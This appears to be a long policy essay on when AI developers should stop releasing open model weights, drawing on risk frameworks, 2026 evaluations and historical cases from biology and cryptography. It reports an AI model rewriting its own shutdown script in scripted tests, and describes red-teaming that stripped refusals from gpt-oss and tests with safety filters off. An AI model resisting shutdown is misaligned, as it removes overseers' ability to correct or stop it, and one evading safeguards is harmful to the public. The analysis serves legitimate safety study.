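Withholding a model also protects little if people can already download an equally dangerous one. It deprives ordinary users of the model and barely hinders an attacker. The developer also has to know at what level of capability a model becomes dangerous, and it cannot test this by letting novices try to make a real weapon. Developers instead use harmless substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work, and then judge what score would be alarming.

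### Marginal risk and how it builds up

The best-known alternative is to measure marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out six steps for measuring it. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties.

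These steps exclude some weak arguments. A model that explains how a disease spreads adds little risk if Wikipedia has the same explanation. A model that writes fraudulent emails adds less risk if spam filters catch such emails whoever wrote them. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those six studies had not shown an increase in risk, not that they were wrong.

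When they applied the steps themselves, they found considerable marginal risk from sexual images made without consent, and low marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws. The second finding rested on the explicit assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. That assumption was reasonable in early 2024, but it is much less secure now that a downloadable model can turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks.

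A more basic problem with marginal risk is that every release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose models become dangerous at 100 on some scale of ability, the best open-weight model is at 70, and developers regard an increase of 5 points as negligible. If one company releases a model at 75, another releases one at 80, and so on, the sixth release is dangerous even though no developer raised the baseline by more than 5 points.

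Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study for OpenAI, that a series of releases could push open models to a high or critical level without any obvious jump. They therefore recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Another remedy is to keep the baseline fixed, for instance by always comparing new models with what people could do in 2023.

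Using the best closed model as the baseline for judging a new open-weight model makes the release look safer than it is, unless attackers can easily get round the closed model's safeguards.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek combined relative and absolute rules in a policy it published on 3 December 2026. The company compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes three levels.

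| Level | The model's ability in a given area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Comparison with fixed "red lines", extra safeguards, tests without external filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above leading closed models | The comparison must show a documented safety margin below the red lines, and the committee must approve |

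A red line is an outcome DeepSeek regards as unacceptable. The company thus uses marginal risk to decide how closely to examine a model, and an absolute limit to decide whether to release one near the frontier. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), DeepSeek's assessors must also record a model's marginal and cumulative contributions to a risk, which should make a series of small increases easier to notice.

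If another company releases a stronger model, a DeepSeek model at L3 today might be at L1 next year, and DeepSeek could then publish its weights after a standard assessment. If every developer used these levels, one developer's permissive decision could allow all the others to release similar models.

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's own management and staff. It is also unclear how firm the policy is, since the Chinese news site 观察者网, in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), noticed on 4 December that DeepSeek had already removed the document from its website.

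### Whether defences are ready

The same model can do much more damage to an unprepared society than to a prepared one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a threshold that depends on society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. A release crosses the threshold when its danger exceeds that ability, given where people will use the model, who might misuse it and what it can do.

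Under this rule, the threshold can rise over time. A model that would be too dangerous this year might be acceptable later, once companies that make DNA to order screen every request or software users install security fixes faster. Open-weight models may speed up these preparations, since defenders can run and adapt them on their own computers. But Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement without giving a formula, so two careful developers could reach opposite conclusions.

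Evidence from cybersecurity is hard to interpret. Lambert cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were strained after October's wave of vulnerability disclosures, and comments that this looks like the system working. The strain does suggest that people are finding and fixing flaws, but it also suggests that the specialists have little capacity left for another wave, which is a reason to delay the next release.

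### Training compute in law

Legislators have mostly preferred thresholds that are easier to measure than capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though a developer can contest this. The Act exempts open-source models from part of its Article 53 unless they carry systemic risk (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

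Above the EU's threshold, openness is no longer a reason for lighter rules. Losing the exemption doesn't make a release illegal, but it gives the developer more duties, including evaluating the model, reducing its systemic risks and reporting serious incidents.

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and can't change the result by preparing the model for a test, but compute is a poor measure of danger. DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the common estimate of six operations per weight per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. Meta used more than ten times as much compute for Llama 3.1 405B, yet R1 was better at reasoning.

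As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability, so a fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of capable models. Distillation makes this worse, because a small model can gain ability from a larger one without repeating its training. Compute is more useful for deciding whether to test a model than for predicting what it can do.

### How much margin to leave

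Even a developer that knew exactly where danger began would need to stop below that point. Suppose again that danger begins at 100. Users could add up to 15 points by fine-tuning a released model or connecting it to better tools, and the developer's tests could be wrong by up to 10 points. A model with a measured score of 75 might really be at 85, and users could then raise it to 100, so the developer should stop releasing weights at a measured score of 75.

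If the model were closed and the developer could reliably prevent those extra 15 points, the threshold would be 90, because the margin would only need to cover errors in the tests. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower measured ability than a closed one. They also cite evidence that the gap between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with model size, so a margin that was enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

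Because of the margin, people lose the use of many models that would have been harmless. Better tests would let the developer withhold fewer of them. If it cut the possible error from 10 points to 4, it could raise the threshold from 75 to 81. Fine-tuning the model before release also helps, because the developer can then measure what users could add instead of guessing. It should still keep some margin, because someone may later fine-tune the model better.

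No real test has a single scale with a known point where danger begins. But the example shows the three numbers a developer has to estimate, two of which can be studied by experiment.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

The most detailed published experiment of this kind is the one Wallace and colleagues ran before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. Other developers of open-weight models had usually reported only how often the model refused harmful requests. The OpenAI team instead altered gpt-oss-120b to try to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

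They imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not train such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. They removed nearly all the model's refusals without making it noticeably less capable. They then trained one version on biology with access to a web browser, and another on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles.

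Extra training helped considerably in biology. The altered model still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on every internal biology test but one, where it was one point ahead. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. The altered model did not match human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than an updated version of DeepSeek's R1.

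Training did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking ability. Every version scored below o3, and no model, including o3, completed an attack on any of five simulated computer networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws in private, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

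OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company asked two questions before the release. The first was whether an attacker could train the model to High capability. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the company's own best training had not reached that level. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well.

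OpenAI thus applied an absolute rule and a marginal one. The comparison with other open models was fairly strict, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss and so probably underestimated the others. Their comparison with o3 was more lenient. In biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get from the closed model by evading its safeguards. An attacker who couldn't evade them would gain more from gpt-oss than the comparison suggests.

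The attack may also have been too weak. Wallace and colleagues used a fairly small set of training examples and simple tools, and did not put back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training text. They acknowledged that the results were noisy. OpenAI also wanted to release the model, and its staff designed most of the tests and judged the results. But few attackers have OpenAI's training software or experience, so the experiment is good evidence about what most people could have done with gpt-oss that year.

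### Tests of the 2026 models

The newest evaluation of a leading open-weight model covers V4 Pro 0813, DeepSeek's main one. DeepSeek paid the Beijing organisation Concordia AI to assess it. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance, whatever the outcome, and did not review or veto the findings. This made the evaluation more independent than OpenAI's study. But *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Concordia used black-box tests, which examine a model's answers without changing its weights. The evaluation was less demanding in this important way, because such tests can't reveal how much danger fine-tuning would add.

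The assessment also came too late to affect the release. DeepSeek published the weights on 13 August, and Concordia published its report on 25 November. Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma* (2026) reports that Concordia found the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the leading closed and open models in all five areas it tested. DeepSeek would therefore probably have put the model at L1 under its later policy.

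More worryingly, in scripted tests the model rewrote the program meant to shut it down 40% of the time without external filters, and 12% of the time with them. DeepSeek runs those filters on its own computers, so people who download the weights don't get them. In a framework published the same month, Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Concordia, left out loss of control because they saw no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. The higher rate without filters is some evidence that it can, though behaviour in scripted tests may not carry over to ordinary use.

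Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first let selected security companies test the model under controlled conditions, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as a good example, although several of them work for Zhipu, which uses the name Z.AI abroad. The stages gave the company several chances to stop, but it still released a model that was unusually good at hacking and whose safeguards Anthropic's researchers could easily bypass.

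Alibaba and Tencent have announced that they will instead reduce their most advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks before releasing the weights, according to 观察者网. If this works, a developer could release a generally stronger model without crossing a threshold for hacking. But the change would have to survive fine-tuning, and it would make the model less useful to defenders, who need some of the same skills.

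A closed model gives its developer more room for error than an open-weight one. SecureBio tested OpenAI's closed model GPT-6.2 Astra for three weeks before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test with the external filters switched off, in which an early version rarely refused to help evade the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. With the filters on, all versions had refused throughout, so the flaw might have done little harm even if SecureBio had missed it. Attackers could run an open-weight model without those filters, so nothing would have stopped them from exploiting the same flaw.

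### Whether test scores predict real harm

A model that scores highly on biology questions may not be able to help a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) examined this in a randomised trial of 153 novices. Some could use AI models available in mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. Both groups attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus.

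The models made no significant difference. About 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. Only four or five people in each group completed them, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that people with AI were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

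This trial measured marginal risk more directly than a written test can, because the comparison group had the tools that people already use. It suggests that developers who relied on test scores in 2025 may have overestimated how much their models would help a beginner. It is much weaker evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026, or about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills that novices lack. Laboratory trials also take months to run and publish, and developers have usually released several newer models by then, so they can't wait for a trial of each one.

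### Different thresholds for weights, methods and safety findings

The threshold for releasing a model's weights needs to be based on what a person could do with the model after altering it, which the developer can test before release. The developer can't test a training method in the same way, because the danger depends on models that other people might later build with it, perhaps with more computing power.

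Training a leading model costs so much that far fewer people can use a published method than can use released weights. If the worry is a lone criminal, this is a reason to allow publication of methods up to a higher level of capability than release of weights. But methods may need the stricter threshold when the worry is a close race between companies, because a competitor can apply a good method to every model it trains from then on. A developer might therefore consider how many months of its lead a paper would remove, separately from whether its current model could help someone make a weapon.

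Most safety findings can be published at any level of capability, because outsiders have more reason to want them when systems are powerful. The exceptions are findings that also serve as instructions for causing harm. When Wallace and colleagues tested whether further training could make gpt-oss dangerous, they published the design and results, described the training only in general terms, and kept the altered weights private. They judged that this would help other developers run similar tests without helping attackers much. If the training had made the model dangerous, even a general description might have revealed too much, though the warning would also have been more valuable.

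### The costs of stopping too early or too late

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the added risk against the benefits or count what people lose when a developer withholds one. The decision depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose withholding a safe model does society 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous one does 50. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected harm is 50*p* from releasing it and 1 − *p* from withholding it. These are equal when *p* is 1/51, so the developer should withhold the model if the chance of danger is above about 2%.

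If releasing a dangerous model does only four times as much harm as withholding a safe one, the same calculation justifies release at up to a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. A single threshold for every kind of harm would therefore be too strict for fraud or too lax for pandemics, so it makes sense that DeepSeek sets separate levels for separate risks.

Stopping too early is usually easier to correct than stopping too late, but it can still do harm. People lose the benefits of an open model, and some users move to another supplier, which may test its models less carefully. If many developers stop early and never reconsider, they may also bring about the concentration of power that Zuckerberg fears. A developer can limit this harm by setting a date to review each decision and releasing the weights once defences have improved.

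This reasoning favours stopping early for risks that could kill very large numbers of people, even if they are unlikely. For most everyday misuse, though, a developer that waits until it is nearly certain a release is safe will probably do more harm than good.

### Acting on a forecast

A threshold based on current abilities may leave too little time to prepare. Suppose a developer's models are improving by 4 points a month on a capability scale, and the developer needs six months to strengthen its security and set up a closed service before they reach 75, so it has to begin when they are at 51. If progress doubles to 8 points a month, it has to begin at 27, when the models may seem quite harmless.

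Anthropic recently acted on such a forecast. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research, which applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models.

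This threshold shows how a developer can avoid waiting for proof that might come too late, although it does not govern open releases, since Anthropic keeps its best models closed. METR had already found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold, and observers could have argued for months about whether a survey or a set of test scores was enough to decide the question. Anthropic could act without resolving that argument because it relied on its expectations.

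Outsiders can't easily check a forecast, however. A company could predict danger to justify withholding a profitable model, or predict slow progress to justify releasing one. Forecasts are also often wrong, and a developer that stops sharing because of abilities that never develop will have caused the harms of secrecy for no benefit. A company can make its forecast easier to judge by stating in advance what it expects, by when, and what it will do if the forecast is wrong.

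A company's stated concern about risk is also more credible if the company gives something up. 观察者网 reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. Losing two months matters in a close race, so the delay is better evidence that Anthropic takes the risk seriously than a sentence in a filing, which might also impress investors with how fast the company is progressing.

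Developers need forecasts more when deciding whether to publish methods than when deciding whether to release weights. Before releasing weights, a developer can test the finished model and needs to predict only what users will add to it. But a training method published today may help competitors build the models of 2028. If a developer keeps publishing until its own systems are dangerous, it will already have published much of what made them dangerous.

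## How did other sciences move from openness to restriction?

Molecular biologists, cryptographers and influenza researchers all published freely until a discovery in their field caused alarm. By then, at least some of the alarming knowledge was already public, as may be the case with AI training methods. Researchers working on "mirror life" have tried to stop earlier, before anyone can build it.

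### Recombinant DNA: a pause on experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria that would copy it. Some feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of colleagues at MIT to discuss the danger. That July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists to postpone two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, one type involved animal tumour viruses and the other would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

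Berg's group called for a moratorium but did not ask anyone to keep the technique secret. Other scientists had already published it, and the group's letter opens with examples of their work. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed the moratorium.

Scientists' voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to its estimated danger. One safeguard was to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines that laboratories had to follow to receive its funding. The feared harms did not appear,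 so NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

The guidelines did not bind private companies, and they restricted some methods more than others. In 1978 Harvard researchers had to travel to a high-security laboratory in England to work on the human insulin gene. A rival team working with the new company Genentech built the gene chemically, a method the rules did not cover, and produced human insulin first.

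### Cryptography: a failed attempt to control publication

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and for decades it had little competition from universities. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate privately without first exchanging a secret key. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised a practical version in 1977, and *Scientific American* described it to the general public that August.

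Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, recounts that Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that papers at its coming symposium might break the law on arms exports. Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA, whose director later said he had acted on his own. The institute held the symposium anyway. Some students let their professors present their papers so that their universities would give them legal backing, and the government took no action.

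The government had more power over patents. When the University of Wisconsin applied to patent an encryption device invented by George Davida, the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or face up to two years in prison. It gave no reason and no end date. After public protests, it withdrew the order in June 1978.

The NSA also tried to influence research through grants. In 1980 its director told the National Science Foundation (NSF) that publishing the likely results of work proposed by Adleman and Rivest would seriously harm national security. The NSF funded both researchers anyway. Adleman's grant required him to show officials any results that might need to be kept secret and to wait up to 60 days for their decision. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant and negotiated a different version.

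A group of academics and the NSA's chief lawyer then looked for a compromise. They rejected compulsory review and proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when submitting them to a journal, with the freedom to ignore its advice. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about only two, and it resolved those concerns with the authors. Davida, a member of the group, opposed the scheme because he thought it might lead to compulsory censorship.

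The voluntary scheme had little to restrain, so two objections in 46 papers is weak evidence that it succeeded. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, but the two papers that best fitted that description had come out before the scheme existed. The law review article *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* concludes that the voluntary scheme failed.

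Secrecy had not prevented the discovery of public-key cryptography either. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had found the main ideas in the early 1970s, and American researchers rediscovered them within a few years, while the British work stayed classified until 1997.

Governments then turned from restricting papers to restricting products. The United States limited exports of strong encryption, and in 1993 the White House announced a plan to protect telephone calls while letting the police listen when the law allowed (ACM, 1994). Few people adopted it, and the government had dropped most of the export limits by 2000. Open publication prevailed partly because defenders needed it. Wallerstein had noted that businesses without good encryption would be vulnerable to fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could weaken national security. Users also have more reason to trust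 a code when many experts have publicly tried to break it.

### H5N1: advice that nobody could enforce

H5N1 is a bird flu that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo separately altered it to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study human flu. Fouchier presented his work at a conference in Malta that September, before any security review (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018, *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*). He and Kawaoka then sent papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

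In December, the US government's expert panel for such questions, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), unanimously recommended that the journals print the papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments (*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, 2024). The board had no legal power to enforce this (Epstein, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, 2025). In January 2012, 39 researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make the virus more transmissible in mammals. They extended it, and it lasted a year in total.

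In March the board reversed itself. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12–6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). Most members now thought the papers would not let someone quickly make a virus that was both deadly and airborne, and that the findings might help health officials recognise dangerous strains in birds. The minority thought Fouchier's paper could be misused immediately, while its benefits would come slowly because surveillance was too weak to catch a new strain before it spread.

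The board also found that nobody had a workable way to give the missing details only to people who needed them, so redaction would have kept the information from health officials as well as from attackers. Unlike the board, the Dutch government had legal power, and it required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*. It granted the licence in April, and both papers were in print by the end of June.

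### From papers to funding

The board observed that officials should identify dangerous research early rather than when a paper is ready to print. US policy has since focused on which experiments the government funds. A 2013 framework allowed funding for this kind of H5N1 research only if the altered virus could also arise naturally. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. Research on a virus that would never have existed outside the laboratory protects people from very little and creates a new danger.

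In 2014 US government laboratories mishandled live anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1. The government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and the pause lasted until a new review system began in December 2017. A broader policy followed in 2024, though Epstein criticises it for leaving out the "No Blue Sky" principle.

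The rules are now much stricter. An executive order suspended some research in May 2025, and in July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" work. Such work includes making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, if the results could seriously harm society. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the earlier suspensions in place until agencies had written detailed guidance and set up an independent review body. Microbiologists have objected that the definitions are too broad. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American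 Society for Microbiology said the government should pay for safer laboratories and training instead of risking a ban on research that could prevent disease.

Even this policy puts few limits on publication. Under it, journals "should consider" review procedures for risky papers but are not required to use them. The policy also does not ban privately funded research, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all of it. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on a list of concern. Someone could therefore use a protein language model to design a dangerous virus without breaking the funding ban, although the ban would apply to a federally funded plan to make the virus.

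### Mirror life: a warning before the capability

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things use only one form of each, with left-handed building blocks for proteins and right-handed ones for DNA. A mirror bacterium would have all of them reversed. None exists, and evolution could not produce one in small steps, but scientists might eventually build one.

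In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might barely respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might therefore spread through soil, animals, crops and people, and no one could distribute a treatment to whole ecosystems. The scientists asked funders to refuse projects aimed at making mirror bacteria, and proposed preventing some earlier steps, such as building a complete mirror genome. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because they may be useful as long-lasting medicines.

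Some of the scientists who warned about mirror life gave up their own plans to create it. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that they included recipients of a $3 million grant awarded in 2019 to build mirror cells. This makes their warning more credible than one from people with nothing to lose.

Not everyone accepts the danger. The biochemist David Perrin told BBC Science Focus (*"Mirror life is a very, very bad idea"*) that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should still work. These claims deserve testing, and researchers can test them without building a mirror organism. But the claims would need to hold for many species to rule out ecological damage.

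Scientists have so far refrained from building mirror organisms, though they do not yet have the technology to do so. BBC Science Focus reported in July 2026 that no group was known to be trying, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra et al., 2026) estimates that scientists might succeed in 10 to 30 years. A UNESCO committee has recommended a global moratorium, but the British research funder UKRI has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist. The United States has gone further by including the creation of mirror organisms in its 2026 funding ban.

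Scientists still disagree about where mirror-life research should stop. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some regard a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, as a red line. Others want to use a mirror ribosome to manufacture medicines. Sebastian Oehm, who helped write the 2024 warning, told BBC Science Focus that the limit should not come "just before the final bad outcome", because a small violation would then be enough to cause disaster. AI developers need a safety margin for much the same reason.

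### What was already public, and who had power

| Field | What people held back | What was already public | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Some experiments, for about seven months, then unsafe methods | The basic technique | Scientists by peer pressure, later funders |
| Cryptography | A few inventions and papers, mostly for months | Public-key cryptography | Government over patents and exports, but hardly over papers |
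| H5N1 | Details of two papers, for about half a year, and experiments for a year | The result and an outline of the work | Journals over printing, funders over later experiments |
| Mirror life | Attempts to build an organism, so far | Many component techniques, but no complete method | Scientists by peer pressure, and some funders |

Restrictions have lasted longest when they covered what people make rather than what they publish. Scientists could pause experiments in 1974 even though the technique was widely known, because each new experiment needed a laboratory, staff and money. Controlling papers was much harder once other people knew the main idea. Training a large AI model also takes scarce resources, but after a developer releases the weights, other people have the finished model and can skip the training.

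None of these cases is a good precedent for the planned switch in AI. The cryptographers and virologists did not announce in advance that they would publish until their work became dangerous and then stop. Recombinant DNA research went in nearly the opposite direction, with scientists starting under strict limits and relaxing them as evidence of safety accumulated. Starting with restrictions is safer when a mistake can't be undone, but more is lost if the postponed work is useful. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers mirror bacteria a promising case for early restraint because they appear to offer few benefits. Oehm similarly argues that the useful molecules are separate from the dangerous organism. In AI, however, the same model often helps attackers find software flaws and helps companies repair them.

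### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

In 2019 and 2020, AI researchers argued about publication mostly by analogy with computer security, where people who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker first and the public later. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) tested this analogy in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* by asking what decides whether a publication prevents more misuse than it causes.

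A publication adds little danger if attackers would have discovered the same thing anyway, or if they can't use it. It most helps people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. What a developer publishes therefore determines who benefits. A new scientific idea mainly helps experts, code helps people who couldn't write it from a paper, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

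How much publication helps defenders depends on whether a good defence exists, whether publication will lead more people to work on it, and how easily the defence can reach everyone who needs it. Software does well on all three. A programmer can often fix a flaw within weeks, and an automatic update can carry the repair to millions of computers. A new biological virus, by contrast, may have no vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe also discuss a method, published in 2003, for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, so publication helped burglars more than publishing a similar software flaw would have helped hackers.

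Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI was often closer to the master key. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's trust in familiar voices, a habit people cannot quickly change. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but someone would have to monitor calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade a detector they can obtain. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

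They did not weigh the other benefits of publication, such as faster science, so their conclusion isn't a case for secrecy overall. Their examples also come from a time when AI systems mostly imitated text and speech. Cybersecurity has since become a main worry, but the favourable analogy with reporting software flaws is still weak. Reporting a flaw tells the software's maker exactly what to repair, while releasing a model that is good at hacking lets attackers search any program for flaws, including old programs that nobody maintains. The Firefox experiment weakens the analogy further, because it showed that even published repairs can help attackers.

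One practice from computer security transfers well to AI. Researchers usually warn a software maker before they tell the public, and Anthropic did something similar when it gave Mythos to selected defenders first. A head start would have helped less with H5N1, since health officials could not have prepared the world for a new flu in a few months.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that someone else would soon publish the same thing. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A developer that follows this advice can be at a disadvantage if its competitors ignore it, and how labs might act together is a separate problem.

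### Why private companies change the comparison

In biology, the US government has mostly restricted research by refusing to fund it. This exempts privately funded research, which is a limited gap because public money supports so much of the work in biology. In AI, a similar exemption would leave out most frontier research and do little to restrain OpenAI or Anthropic, whose money comes from investors and customers. A government that wanted to stop a company from publishing or releasing something would probably need a law, and in the United States that law might face the same free-speech objections that cryptographers raised.

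Companies can also restrict their own work far more easily than a scientific field can. Berg had to persuade scientists in many countries, while a company's managers can tell staff not to publish. But outsiders may never learn enough to challenge the company's decision. After the H5N1 vote, anyone could read the majority's and the minority's reasons, and virologists could dispute them. When a company withholds a training method, other researchers usually can't tell whether it was dangerous or just commercially valuable.

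Government review of AI papers would be harder than it was for cryptography. Wallerstein doubted that the voluntary scheme would work elsewhere, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who wrote fewer than 100 papers a year, and few of the papers caused problems. The NSA also understood the subject well because it used cryptography itself. NeurIPS, a single AI conference, received more than 20,000 papers in 2025. No agency could examine all of them closely, and the most important methods may never appear in a paper. Leading open-weight models are released much less often, and by only a few companies, so a government could more realistically review those releases, at least for companies within its borders.

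## How has OpenAI carried out the restriction it forecast?

OpenAI first acted on its charter's forecast in February 2019, ten months after making it, when it decided not to release the full version of GPT-2. This language model had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) quotes the forecast that OpenAI would publish less and describes GPT-2 as potentially "the early beginnings of such concerns".

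### GPT-2 and the staged release

GPT-2 could write a page or more of coherent English, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, send spam and fill social media with abuse. It published a paper about the model, along with the weights of a version less than a tenth of the size, but withheld the full model's weights, the training text and the training code. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could build the same model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

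OpenAI then released larger versions in stages.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version with public weights | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | Some outsiders had the skill to reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a model about this good |
| August | 774 million | It had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
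| November | 1.5 billion | Others had released larger models, and it had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

Between release stages, OpenAI gave outside researchers access to the larger versions. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, though a person had picked some of the better samples. By November, readers gave the full model 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the 774-million version 6.72. OpenAI treated this small difference as a reason to release the full model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector also recognised only about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

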